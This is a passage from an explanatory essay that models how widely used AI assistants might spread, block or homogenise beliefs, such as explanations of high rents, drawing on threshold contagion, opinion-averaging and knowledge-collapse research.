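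They then reanalysed a field trial in Honduras, where villagers received tickets to exchange for chlorine to purify water or for multivitamins. In some villages, the trial's researchers had first approached the 5% of people whom others most often named as friends or family. Where ties were more concentrated, fewer villagers redeemed the chlorine tickets. Redemption of the multivitamin tickets was flat or rose slightly with concentration, and one village accounted for most of the rise.

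The contrast fits the theory, but the researchers had approached the best-connected people in only nine villages for each product. Hsiao and Christakis also inferred chlorine's higher threshold from its lower uptake, and people might have avoided chlorine for reasons unrelated to their neighbours, such as its taste. The villages provide some evidence that the effect of concentration occurs outside simulations, though the simulations isolate it more cleanly.

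Scale-free networks spread beliefs poorly even when the threshold is a number of contacts instead of a share of them. In *Failure in complex social networks*, Centola simulated networks of 10,000 people with four contacts each on average, where most people adopted only after two of their contacts had. He removed people from a scale-free network and from one where contacts were more evenly distributed. Once he had removed about 0.02% of the scale-free network, or two people, cascades reached less than half of it. In the more even network, cascades reached about 70% of people at best, and they still did so after he had removed 5%.

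Removing the best-connected people from Centola's scale-free network had the same effect as removing random ones. The network was weak because many people had very few contacts, and so few alternative routes to a second source. A city where everyone consults an assistant isn't necessarily like this, because people can keep all their friends when they start using one. The comparison is more worrying if the assistant replaces conversations with other people.

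### How many friends is an assistant worth?

A hub is only one source for each user, however often she consults it. Suppose a tenant comes to believe that investors cause high rents once at least 20% of her contacts express that belief. None of her nine friends does, but her assistant's answers do. If she counts the assistant as one more contact, the share is 1/10, or 10%, and she doesn't adopt the belief. If she gives the assistant as much weight as three friends, the share is 3/12, or 25%, and she does.

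In general, an assistant with the weight of *w* friends can convert a person with *n* friends on its own if

*w*/(*n* + *w*) ≥ φ, which means *w* ≥ φ*n*/(1 − φ)

The tenant needs to give the assistant the weight of at least 2.25 friends for it to persuade her on its own. Someone with four friends and the same threshold needs to give it the weight of only one, and someone with nine friends and a threshold of 0.5 needs to give it the weight of nine. If one of the tenant's friends already blames investors, a weight of one is enough, because that friend and the assistant make up two of her ten contacts. Changing the assistant's weight, which the basic models set to one, can therefore reverse the prediction.

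Surveys suggest that most people don't give assistants special authority, at least for news. In 2026, the Reuters Institute found that 20% of people trusted news from AI assistants, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* describes a YouGov survey of 19 markets in which search engines led assistants on trust by more than 40 percentage points.

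People who use assistants trust them more than non-users do, and users are the people whose beliefs an assistant can change directly. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of users trusted news from assistants, compared with 17% of non-users. The American Press Institute found that Americans aged 13 and over had less confidence in assistants than in local news, national news or influencers, but among people who used each source, confidence in the four was close. Some of the gap between users and non-users probably exists because people who trust assistants are more likely to start using them.

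Experiments come closer to measuring weight. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation and could revise their answer. In their final forecasts, they gave a weight of 0.55 to a recommendation from either a personal AI or a human expert, and 0.65 to one from an enterprise AI. The estimate for the human expert was imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.71). If these results apply more widely, an assistant counts for about as much as one expert. That may be more than one friend, but the experiment didn't compare the two. Participants could also move their forecasts part of the way towards the advice, whereas in a threshold model a person either adopts a belief or doesn't.

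Trust doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations were about the same in all three groups. Human advice made no difference either, so a single conversation may rarely change this kind of decision. The result is still a reason not to treat a high trust rating as a large value of *w*.

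Asking a second assistant may not help much. If two assistants blame investors and none of the tenant's nine friends do, the share is 2/11, or about 18%, still below her threshold. She may also doubt that the assistants are separate sources. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) points out that it is easy to set up several AI agents that use the same data, so agreement between them needn't make a claim more likely to be true. It is unclear whether people discount such agreement. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes mixed findings, including one study which suggested that users treat AI as a search or calculation tool and don't see agreement among several agents as a sign of reliability.

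### A hub that holds the established view

Basic threshold models don't predict that a hub will narrow beliefs by spreading new ones. A hub whose threshold is a share of its contacts adopts a new belief late. Even a hub that adopts early is only one source for each user, which is enough to persuade only people with few contacts, low thresholds or unusual trust in the hub.

In threshold models, a hub can slow the replacement of a belief that most people already hold. Suppose everyone in a city has five friends, few of whom know each other, and a threshold of 0.2, meaning that they adopt a new belief once 20% of their contacts hold it. One friend is then enough to convert anyone, so a new explanation of high rents can spread from a single tenant to everyone linked to her by a chain of friends. If everyone also consults an assistant that gives the old explanation, each person has six contacts,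 and one adopter is only 17% of them. The first tenant can no longer convert any of her friends, even though their thresholds haven't changed.

The new explanation could still spread among people who share several friends, since two adopters out of six are enough, which again favours close groups at the edge of the network. This spread becomes harder as people give the assistant more weight, so trust that would help the assistant spread a new belief also helps preserve an old one. For example, a person with nine friends needs two of them to adopt the explanation if the assistant counts as one contact, and three if it counts as three.

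*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) found a similar resistance to change in simulated groups of AI agents. The agents were more likely to adopt a claim as more of their peers endorsed it, and the likelihood rose fairly sharply around a threshold. Once they reached a consensus, removing it was much harder than establishing it. These were language models influencing each other, so the result is only a hint about people, who may have other reasons to change their minds.

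Blocking a new belief doesn't reduce the diversity of beliefs. If 95% of the city holds the old explanation and 5% holds the new one, the effective number of beliefs is about 1.2. Without the assistant, a full cascade would raise that number for a while and then lower it to 1, whereas with the assistant it could stay at 1.2 for years. The city would miss the period of disagreement but keep both explanations, when a completed cascade would have left only one.

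## How one shared answer can start a cascade among friends

An assistant can spread a belief without first picking it up from its users. If it already attributes high rents to investors, everyone who asks it about rents reads some version of that explanation, whatever their friends think. Most users may ignore it, but a few accept it without hearing it from anyone else. These users become seeds, each a source of the explanation for their own friends. A tenant whose friends had never mentioned investors may soon hear about them from three people who all asked the same assistant.

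Threshold models can predict narrowing this way. Like any hub, the assistant is only one source for each user, but it seeds a belief throughout the network, and friends then supply the other sources people need to adopt it.

### An older theory about mass media

In the 1940s, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues argued that the mass media influence most people indirectly, through opinion leaders who take ideas from the media, add their own interpretation and pass them on. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed this account, called the two-step flow, in 1955.

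An assistant roughly fits the first step of the two-step flow, and the users who accept its answer fit the second. But someone who asked an assistant about rents may not have the standing among friends that an opinion leader has. A follower in the two-step flow can also take a view from a single leader. If people instead need to hear a claim from several friends, its spread depends on how many users accepted the answer and whether those users have friends in common.

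The interpretation that Katz and Lazarsfeld described could also weaken the effect. One user might retell the assistant's answer as a story about foreign buyers and another as a complaint about landlords. A friend who hears both may not count them as the same explanation.

### When 4% fails and 6% succeeds

In a hypothetical city, everyone has ten contacts in a random network and adopts the investor explanation once at least three of them hold it. A share *s* of residents are seeds, who accepted the explanation from the assistant alone. This example illustrates how many seeds a cascade needs, and its numbers don't come from any study.

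Take a tenant who hasn't adopted the explanation, and let *q* be the probability that a given friend of hers has. The friend is a seed with probability *s*. A friend who isn't a seed adopts only if at least three of their other nine contacts have. (The tenth is the tenant, who hasn't.) Each of those nine has also adopted with probability *q*, so

*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*) · P[Bin(9, *q*) ≥ 3]

Bin(9, *q*) is the number of adopters among nine people who each adopt with probability *q*. The equation can be solved by starting with *q* = *s*, computing the right-hand side, using the result as the new *q*, and repeating until *q* stops changing. The final share of adopters in the city is *s* + (1 − *s*) · P[Bin(10, *q*) ≥ 3], which uses ten contacts instead of nine because it counts all of a person's contacts.

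The outcome depends on whether *s*, the share of seeds, is above or below about 5.2%. Suppose 20% of the city asks the assistant about rents and 20% of those people accept its explanation, making 4% of the city seeds. Only about 0.6% of people have three seeds among their friends, and adoption stops at about 5% of the city. If 30% of those who ask accept the explanation, 6% of the city are seeds, and nearly everyone adopts the explanation.

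Even the successful cascade starts slowly. The probability that a given friend has adopted the belief rises from 6% to only about 10% in the first four rounds. It reaches 17% after eight rounds and passes 99% in the twelfth. A survey during the early rounds could easily miss the difference between a city where the belief is about to take over and one where it has almost stopped spreading.

The two outcomes also have opposite effects on belief diversity. If the city was evenly divided among four other explanations, the failed cascade adds a fifth and raises the effective number of beliefs from 4 to about 4.5, while the successful cascade lowers it to 1.

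The calculation is a special case of a method in James Gleeson and Diarmuid Cahalane's *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks* (2007), which gives the average size of a cascade in Watts's model for any distribution of contacts. The paper also shows that the conditions for a large cascade depend sensitively on the number of seeds. Watts's condition, which assumes very few seeds, would rule out any large cascade in this city.

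A simulation in *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) gives a similar number. In a network of 4,500 people with 11.5 contacts on average and a threshold of about a quarter, cascades started to take over the whole network at about 215 seeds, just under 5% of the population, in perhaps one run in five. The change from too few seeds to enough typically happened within about 10% of that seed count.

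The jump is easier to understand by looking at the people who never adopt. In the hypothetical city, each of them must have at least eight contacts who also never adopt, because three adopters would be enough to convert them. They therefore depend on each other, much like the tenants who went on blaming planning rules. *On percolation in random graphs with given vertex degrees* (2008) contains a theorem about groups of this kind, in which everyone still has at least a set number of ties inside the group after some people drop out at random. If the seeds are the people who drop out, the theorem gives the same critical share of 5.2%. With slightly fewer seeds, about 90% of the city still belongs to such a group, but the whole group collapses with slightly more.

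### How thresholds and friendships change the result

The critical share is very sensitive to the number of adopters people need. The same calculation gives these results:

| Adopters each person needs, out of ten contacts | Critical share of seeds |
|---|---|
| Two | 0.8% |
| Three | 5.2% |
| Four | 12.6% |
| Two, three or four (a third of people each) | 2.4% |

The average person in the last row needs three adopters, as in the original city, but the critical share is less than half as large. People who need only two adopters adopt early and help convert the rest. Seeding 4% of people, which failed in the original city, would therefore succeed here.

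Karampourniotis, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2015) found the same pattern in *The Impact of Heterogeneous Thresholds on Social Contagion with Multiple Initiators*, which simulated networks where people had ten contacts on average. The critical share fell as thresholds became more unequal. Once thresholds varied widely enough, the tipping point disappeared, and adoption rose smoothly with the number of seeds. Unequal thresholds can also limit a cascade, because some people become very hard to convert. When there were many seeds, this effect could outweigh the help from people with low thresholds.

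It is hard to say which row of the table is closest to real beliefs. Researchers can estimate thresholds from data, but *Message-Passing Methods for Complex Contagions* (2017) warns that this is difficult and arguably circular.

Users who don't accept the assistant's answer can still help it spread. In the 4% example, another 16% of the city asked about rents and remained unconvinced. If they count the assistant as one of the three sources they need, two friends can convince them. That change alone lets the explanation reach nearly everyone.

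The effect of clustering is harder to predict because of the trade-off between reinforcement and reach. In *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (2010), Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson extended Gleeson and Cahalane's method to networks with triangles of mutual friends. They derived a criterion for whether more clustering makes a cascade larger or smaller, and the answer depends on the network.

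Seeds can also cluster. Suppose only half of the city uses assistants, and users are friends only with other users. If seeds make up 4% of the whole city, they make up 8% of users, well above the critical share. All the users adopt the investor explanation, but it never reaches the other half of the city, which remains evenly split among the four older explanations. The effective number of beliefs is still exactly 4, although half of the city now shares one explanation.

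Seeds with many contacts also start cascades more easily. In simulations of 5,000 people with ten contacts on average, *Threshold-limited spreading in social networks with multiple initiators* (2013) found that choosing the people with the most contacts as seeds worked better than the two other methods it tested. An assistant doesn't choose who believes its answers, but the critical share would be lower if those people happened to have many friends.

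### AI agents as contacts

Some of a person's online contacts may be AI agents, whose thresholds would then matter too. Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, found that language models generally had lower thresholds than people. The researchers took choice experiments from two settings, with 277 and 284 human participants, and repeated them using agents that run on language models. The experiments used a conjoint design, which varies the features of each option to estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

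Adoption was 1.14 times as high with artificial agents as with people in one setting, and 2.22 times as high in the other. This gap suggests that the effect depends heavily on what is spreading.

The study's current version, from November 2026, covers five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 mini was an exception to the pattern. All five models are at least a year old, and the two newest are smaller, cheaper versions of their companies' models, so the results may not apply to the assistants most people use now.

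The agents were also choosing for themselves, which an assistant doesn't do when a tenant asks it about rents. The study is more relevant to social networks that include both people and AI accounts. There, agents with low thresholds could adopt a claim early and become the second or third source a person needs before adopting it too. This could happen with any claim that is starting to spread, including one that no assistant had suggested.

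### Seeds that keep arriving

A fifth of a city is unlikely to ask an assistant about rents in the same week, since a smaller share of people had asked AI any factual question in the week before Simon's survey. But an assistant can keep answering the same question for years, so the seeds can accumulate.

Karampourniotis and colleagues note that the final size of a cascade doesn't depend on whether the seeds arrive together or one at a time. If another 0.5% of the hypothetical city accepts the assistant's explanation each month, and nobody changes their mind, the total passes 5.2% in the eleventh month. Very little happens before then, and afterward nearly everyone adopts the explanation, although the assistant's answer and its number of users haven't changed.

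A cascade depends on people keeping the belief. If a tenth of the seeds abandon it each month, seeds level off at about 5% of the city, just below the critical share. A cascade also requires the assistant to give the same answer each time. If it blames investors half the time and interest rates the other half, seeds making up 6% of the city split into 3% for each explanation, and neither explanation spreads far.

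*Kinetics of Social Contagion* (2015) models this kind of steady outside influence. It extends Watts's model with "immune" people who never adopt and a constant flow of information that keeps creating new adopters. Adoption can take off suddenly when few people are immune, but it grows gradually when more are, even if the remaining people still form a connected network.

*Local cascades induced global contagion* (2016) applies a similar model to the adoption of online services. As the share of immune people rises, adoption slows, and most adopters take up the service because of outside influence rather than their friends. Similarly, if many people in a city have no interest in why rents are high, most of those who blame investors could have got that explanation directly from an assistant, in which case friends would have contributed little to any narrowing of beliefs.

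### Three friends who repeat one answer

The threshold rule depends only on how many friends hold a belief, regardless of where they got it, so a person can become much more confident than the evidence justifies.

Suppose a tenant thinks the investor explanation is as likely to be true as false. Three friends each give her independent evidence for it. One has looked at sales records, another works for a letting agency, and the third has read a study of a different city. Each piece of evidence is three times as likely to turn up if the explanation is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. The likelihood ratios of independent evidence multiply, so the odds move from 1:1 to 27:1, a probability of about 96%.

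If a tenant's three friends all repeat the same answer from an assistant, and that answer has a likelihood ratio of 3, she has only one piece of evidence. Her odds should move to 3:1, or 75%. If she becomes 96% confident instead, she has made the error of false confirmation, which is treating several reports from one origin as independent. She may still be right about rents, but she is more confident than the evidence justifies.

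Centola and Macy argue that people find a claim more credible when they hear it from several others. This makes it easy to mistake agreement among friends for independent confirmation. Three friends are unlikely to have invented the same explanation, but they could all be repeating a mistake by the assistant.

Friends can add some evidence. A friend who knows the housing market might repeat the answer only if it seems plausible to her, which would make her repeating it stronger evidence than hearing it from someone who repeats everything. If each friend's judgement has a likelihood ratio of 1.3, the three friends and the assistant together justify a probability of about 87%.

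The cascade could depend on whether people notice that the reports share an origin. If everyone in the hypothetical city treated all reports from the assistant as one source, nobody could reach a threshold of three. The explanation would not spread beyond the seeds, even if they made up 6% of the city.

### Do people discount repeated sources?

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested whether people make this mistake. In the first experiment, 240 Americans read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read one pessimistic article and four optimistic ones, each citing a different expert. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated their agreement with the optimistic view from 0 to 100.

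Four articles that each cited a different expert made people 15 points more confident than a single optimistic article did. When all four cited the same expert, the increase was 13 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most people could identify which experts the articles had cited, so they hadn't simply overlooked the repetition.

Participants might reasonably have assumed that four journalists had each checked the expert's claims. So in a second experiment, Yousif and colleagues used invented student essays about a Swedish tax policy and told participants that the students had to cite sources. They also gave all the groups the same facts, so that people who read more essays didn't learn more. The result was almost the same, with increases of 12 points for different sources and 11 for a repeated one.

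Asking people to think about the sources helped a little at most. In a third experiment, participants had to identify the sources before rating their confidence. The repeated expert still raised their confidence by 11 points, compared with 14 for different experts. When Yousif and colleagues left out the highest and lowest fifth of the ratings, people seemed to discount the repeated expert somewhat. A second run gave the same results, including the partial discount.

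In a fourth experiment, half of the participants said before reading the articles that agreement between independent sources is more believable, while a third said both kinds of agreement are equally believable. Among those who preferred independent sources, reading different experts raised confidence by 20 points, and reading the same expert repeatedly raised it by 14. That difference wasn't statistically significant either, but with only about 80 people, the comparison could have missed a modest tendency to trust the repeated expert less.

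The illusion mostly disappeared in a fifth experiment, about whether a bear had appeared at a high school. Four reports from different witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, but four reports that all relied on one witness raised it by only 4. People seem to understand that repeating one person's sighting in more articles doesn't add evidence. The mistake is more likely for questions that require interpretation, such as those about Japan's economy or the causes of high rents.

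These experiments measured confidence in what strangers had written, within a single session. Friends could produce a weaker illusion if a tenant knows which of them repeat everything they read. They could also produce a stronger one, because the articles named their expert, whereas a friend who talks about investors over dinner may not mention that the idea came from an assistant. The origin becomes even harder to see when someone who never used the assistant repeats what three friends told them.

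### How often do people pass answers on?

In the hypothetical city, every adopter influences all ten contacts, but real people mention a belief to only some of their friends. A view about rents stays private until someone brings it up, unlike the equals signs on Facebook.

There seem to be no good data on how often people pass on what an assistant has told them. Companies count users and prompts, and survey researchers ask people what they use AI for and whether they trust it. Neither kind of data shows what users later tell their friends, or whether they mention the assistant.

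The missing number, the probability that an adopter tells a given friend, could reverse the result. If that probability is 80%, the critical share of seeds rises from 5.2% to about 7.6%, so the cascade that succeeded with 6% now fails. If adopters tell only half of their friends, the critical share rises to about 19%. If a fifth of the city asks about rents, about 95% of those people would then have to accept the assistant's explanation outright to start a cascade.

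## What averaging models predict when everyone consults the same source

In averaging models, people move part of the way towards each view they hear, so an assistant that gives everyone the same answer moves everyone towards that answer.

Suppose each tenant in a city has an estimate, *p*, of how much of the rise in rents is due to investors, and the assistant's answer is *a*. Each time a tenant asks, her estimate moves from *p* to

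(1 − β)*p* + β*a*

where β is the weight she gives the answer, between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1 and the assistant attributes 30% of the rise to investors, a tenant who started at 90% moves to 84%, and one who started at 10% moves to 12%. The gap between them falls from 80 percentage points to 72. Each further consultation removes a tenth of the remaining gap. After ten, the gap is 28 points, or 35% of its original size, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35.

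The spread of beliefs across the whole city shrinks in the same proportion. Suppose the estimates initially form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a researcher counts all estimates within the same five-point band as one belief. The effective number of beliefs then falls from about 17 to about 6, even though nobody has crossed a threshold or needed a friend's agreement.

This calculation assumes that each new estimate replaces the old one. If people weigh every answer against their first belief, the first consultation reduces the spread to 90% of its starting value and the next nine don't reduce it further. Few people ask the same question ten times, so the weight they give to one answer probably matters more than repetition. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people gave a personal AI's advice a weight of 0.55. At that weight,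 one consultation cuts the spread to 45% of its starting value, even among people who stay anchored to their first belief.

The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the same answer. If answers instead vary at random around a common average, each tenant's estimate still settles near that average. With β at 0.1, the estimates end up about 23% as spread out as the answers. People's estimates stay further apart if the answers differ consistently from one user to the next, for example because they lean towards what each user already thinks.

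The spread of beliefs shrinks gradually as β rises, with no tipping point like the one between 4% and 6% of seeds. After ten consultations, 60% of the original spread remains if β is 0.05, 35% if it is 0.1 and 11% if it is 0.2.

A survey could still record a sudden change. Because a tenant can't be halfway between blaming investors and blaming planning rules, the model averages her confidence in each explanation instead. Suppose the city has four equal groups, each 70% confident in its own explanation and 10% confident in each of the others, and the assistant always blames investors. With β at 0.1, the tenants who blamed planning rules still favour that explanation after four consultations, by 46% to 41%. After the fifth, they favour investors by 47% to 41%, and everyone else favours investors too. If the survey asks each person for one explanation, the effective number of beliefs falls from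 4 to 1 in a single step. If the tenants stay anchored to their first beliefs, they never switch, and the survey results don't change. In a real city, people would start with different levels of confidence, so they would switch at different times.

### When friends average too

The statistician Morris DeGroot applied the same kind of averaging to conversations between people in 1974. In each round, a person's new belief is a weighted average of the beliefs of everyone they listen to, usually including themselves:

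*p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ(*t*)

*T*ᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*, and each person's weights add up to 1. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, and beliefs don't cycle, the whole population ends up with the same belief.

DeGroot's model therefore predicts that beliefs narrow completely even without an assistant. Real populations have talked for centuries and still disagree, so the model leaves something out. It is more useful for working out how fast people converge and on which belief.

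The final consensus is a weighted average of everyone's starting beliefs, and a person's influence is their weight in that average. Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson studied in 2010 when this consensus is accurate. As Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) put it in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, crowds stay wise only if the influence of the most influential person becomes negligible as the group grows.

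Suppose 1,000 tenants each estimate how much rents have risen, with independent errors of about 20 percentage points. If they all have equal influence, their errors mostly cancel out, and the consensus is typically off by about 0.6 points. If one tenant has 30% of the influence and the others share the rest, the consensus is typically off by about 6 points, and adding more tenants would hardly reduce that error.

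A hub breaks Golub and Jackson's condition easily. Suppose everyone gives the hub a weight of *b*, however they divide the rest among themselves and their friends, and the hub gives its users' beliefs a combined weight of *c* when it updates its own. The hub's influence is then

*b*/(*b* + *c*)

If both weights are 0.1, the hub has half of all the influence, whether it has a thousand users or a billion. If the hub never updates, *c* is 0 and the hub has all the influence, so everyone eventually adopts its position.

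### Central people and crowd estimates

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested how central individuals affect a group's estimates. They randomly assigned participants to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group, randomised positions within the networks, and compared each group's estimates before and after social influence. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal. Group estimates became more accurate in the decentralised networks, while centralised networks undermined accuracy.

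In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (2022), Centola calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. But Almaatouq and colleagues found that its effect depends on how people's first guesses are distributed. They reanalysed four experiments in which 2,885 participants in 99 groups made 15,562 individual estimates. When the first guesses roughly followed a bell curve, groups with less centralised influence made smaller errors. In most of the tasks, however, a few first guesses were extremely high, and more centralised influence helped.

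An average is sensitive to one wild guess. If nine people guess about 300 calories and one guesses 5,000, the group's average is 770. A central person chosen at random will probably be one of the nine and pull the group back towards 300.

Almaatouq and colleagues' result applies to numerical questions with a correct answer, and the central person in their model knows no more than anyone else. An assistant may be much more accurate than its typical user about calories or rents. If so, giving it a lot of influence could make beliefs both more accurate and more alike. Golub and Jackson's condition matters when such a source is wrong, because the crowd can no longer cancel out the error.

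### An assistant that learns from its users

An assistant's answers also depend partly on what people believe, because developers train models on text that people write. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds this feedback to DeGroot's model. In this version, everyone starts with one private clue about the truth and gets no further evidence, and the assistant has no evidence of its own.

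In each round, the training data contain a weighted average of what people currently believe:

*m*(*t*) = Σ αᵢ *p*ᵢ(*t*)

The training weights αᵢ add up to 1. People who write more online, or whose posts get more attention, may have larger weights. The assistant's next answer combines its previous answer with this average:

*a*(*t* + 1) = ρ*a*(*t*) + (1 − ρ)*m*(*t*)

The refresh rate depends on ρ, the share of the old answer that carries over. A low ρ means fast retraining, so the answer closely follows current beliefs, while a high ρ means that older beliefs continue to matter. Each person then averages the assistant's answer with the beliefs of the people they listen to:

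*p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ(*t*) + βᵢ*a*(*t*)

Here βᵢ is how much person i relies on the assistant. Everyone again converges on a single belief. Because all the clues are equally informative, the best possible consensus is their simple average. Acemoglu and colleagues call the distance between the actual consensus and this average the learning gap, and ask whether the assistant makes it smaller.

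The main case is a population with a majority and a minority who talk more within their own group than across groups. Suppose two-thirds of a city belong to the majority, and people are five times as likely to have a tie to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The majority's clues should make up 66.7% of the consensus, but without an assistant they make up 75.9%, because majority members hear mainly from each other and are a large share of the people the minority hears from.

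If the training weights match the sizes of the groups, Acemoglu and colleagues' formula gives the majority these shares of the consensus:

| | Everyone's reliance is 10% | Majority's reliance is 5%, minority's is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| Fast retraining (ρ = 0.1) | 73.8% | 78.2% |
| Slow retraining (ρ = 0.9) | 70.6% | 72.4% |

When everyone relies on the assistant equally, it improves the consensus whether it is retrained quickly or slowly. But when the minority relies on it much more than the majority does, fast retraining makes the consensus worse than it would be with no assistant. A quickly retrained assistant repeats current beliefs, which the majority has already shaped, so minority members hear the majority's view from their contacts and again from the assistant. A slowly retrained assistant still gives weight to what people believed before they had influenced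 each other much.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for strongly segregated populations. They look for training weights that would improve the consensus across a wide range of segregation levels and patterns of reliance on the assistant, because developers don't know either exactly. A range of weights that works in every case exists if ρ is above a critical value, but not if it is below.

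Slow retraining doesn't correct for bad training weights, though. If the majority gets 90% of the training weight in this city and everyone's reliance on the assistant is 10%, the majority's share of the consensus is 79.1% with fast retraining and 83.9% with slow retraining. Giving the minority extra weight doesn't reliably help either. When reliance is low, the extra weight improves the consensus at moderate levels of segregation but can make it worse at low or high levels.

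Acemoglu and colleagues call the critical value of ρ a threshold, but it concerns how fast the assistant updates, not how people adopt beliefs. The model also can't show that assistants cause narrowing, because the effective number of beliefs ends at 1 with or without an assistant. The assistant does change which consensus people reach and how accurate it is.

The assistant can also change how quickly people reach consensus. If everyone's reliance on it is β, it multiplies the difference between the two groups' beliefs by an extra factor of 1 − β in each round. In a more segregated city, where ties within a group are 40 times as likely as ties across groups, the difference takes about 11 rounds to halve without an assistant and about four with one if β is 0.1. Real populations may never reach the consensus in DeGroot's model, so the speed of convergence could matter more for belief diversity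 than the final consensus.

### One assistant or several

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global assistant with local ones, which could be specialised AI models or older institutions such as local newspapers. This version has two topics, and each group has first-hand evidence about only one. Each local assistant covers one topic, trains only on the group that knows about it and has more influence on that group than on the other.

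Local assistants bring the consensus closer to the truth on both topics than no assistant would. Replacing them with a global assistant makes the consensus less accurate on at least one topic, because the global assistant uses the same training weights for both. If those weights give one group's beliefs 70% of the consensus on both topics, the other group's beliefs make up only 30%, even on the topic that only that other group knows about.

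Some of this advantage comes from the model's assumptions. The model gives people without evidence a starting belief of zero and averages it in as if it were an informed estimate, so an assistant that ignores them is bound to do better. A real global assistant can also draw mainly on medical text for medical questions and on housing research for questions about rents. The argument for local assistants is strongest where a global assistant can't identify which people know the subject.

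Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied a similar question using actual language models. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its part. The copies then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among them for the next round of training. After each of ten rounds, Hodel and West measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

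A single model did best at first, because it trained on all the original data instead of a share of it, but it deteriorated quickly once it trained on its own output. Averaged over all ten rounds, a group of four models did best. With a larger version of the model, the best number was sixteen. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round helped the single model most but barely changed the best number of models.

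Hodel and West argue that this happens because a model learns little from text that resembles its own output, but can still learn from another model's text. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) cites related findings that a model trained repeatedly on its own outputs may improve at first, but that further rounds narrow its range of behaviour.

Hodel and West count models with the formula used for the effective number of beliefs. Applying it to Comscore's estimates of where Americans send their prompts gives at most about 3.9 effective assistants. This figure is hard to compare with their best result, though it seems close, because their models started from separate parts of the data, while commercial assistants learn from much of the same text. The experiment also used models with at most about 350 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and it measured the quality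 of the models' predictions rather than human beliefs.

### How rare knowledge can disappear

An assistant that gives more than one answer can still narrow beliefs by leaving out unusual ones. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, each of 25 people can pay for a sample from the whole distribution, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, or do nothing. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge.

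People in this model earn more when a sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so ideas become more valuable as they become rarer. Everyone can see what earlier samples earned and adjust their choices. Even so, with Peterson's default settings, when AI samples cost 20% less than full ones, public knowledge ends up 2.3 times as far from the truth as when there is no discount.

However, the default settings are severe because AI samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which excludes more than two-fifths of the distribution. When Peterson widened the range to two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. Faster learning about the value of rare ideas also reduced the damage.

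Public knowledge keeps narrowing only if each new generation treats what is currently public as everything there is to know. AI samples then come from the middle of an already narrowed range, which narrows it further. Without generations, rare ideas become less common, but the loss stabilises. A generation could also be a round of AI retraining, which could make the process much faster.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use the same term for a different mechanism. When people work something out for themselves, they learn about their own situation and also add a little to what the community knows. If an assistant tells them about their own situation, they put in less effort, and the community's stock of general knowledge shrinks. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that this collapse is conditional, and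 that shared knowledge is likely to survive if professional norms or curiosity keep people working things out for themselves.

An assistant that searches the web may find articles based on its own earlier answers, so feedback doesn't need to wait for retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for candidates for the best movie of all time and then writes the article herself. A detector of AI-generated text wouldn't flag the article, even though its contents came from the model. Writers who rely on Google's top results can create the same loop, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of the assistant, this would be like a low ρ, since a new article can affect answers as soon as a search engine finds it.

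### When feedback turns an error into a consensus

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study how a population could become confident in a false belief and stay that way. Their model has one assistant and *N* − 1 users who all want to estimate the same quantity. The users don't talk to each other, but unlike in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, they keep collecting new evidence.

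The problem is double counting. A user tells the assistant what she believes, including what she learned from it earlier. The assistant treats her belief as new evidence, combines it with everyone else's and reports the result with more confidence. She then treats that answer as independent of her own belief and becomes more confident too. Friends who repeat one answer can create the same false confirmation, but with the assistant it can happen again in every round.

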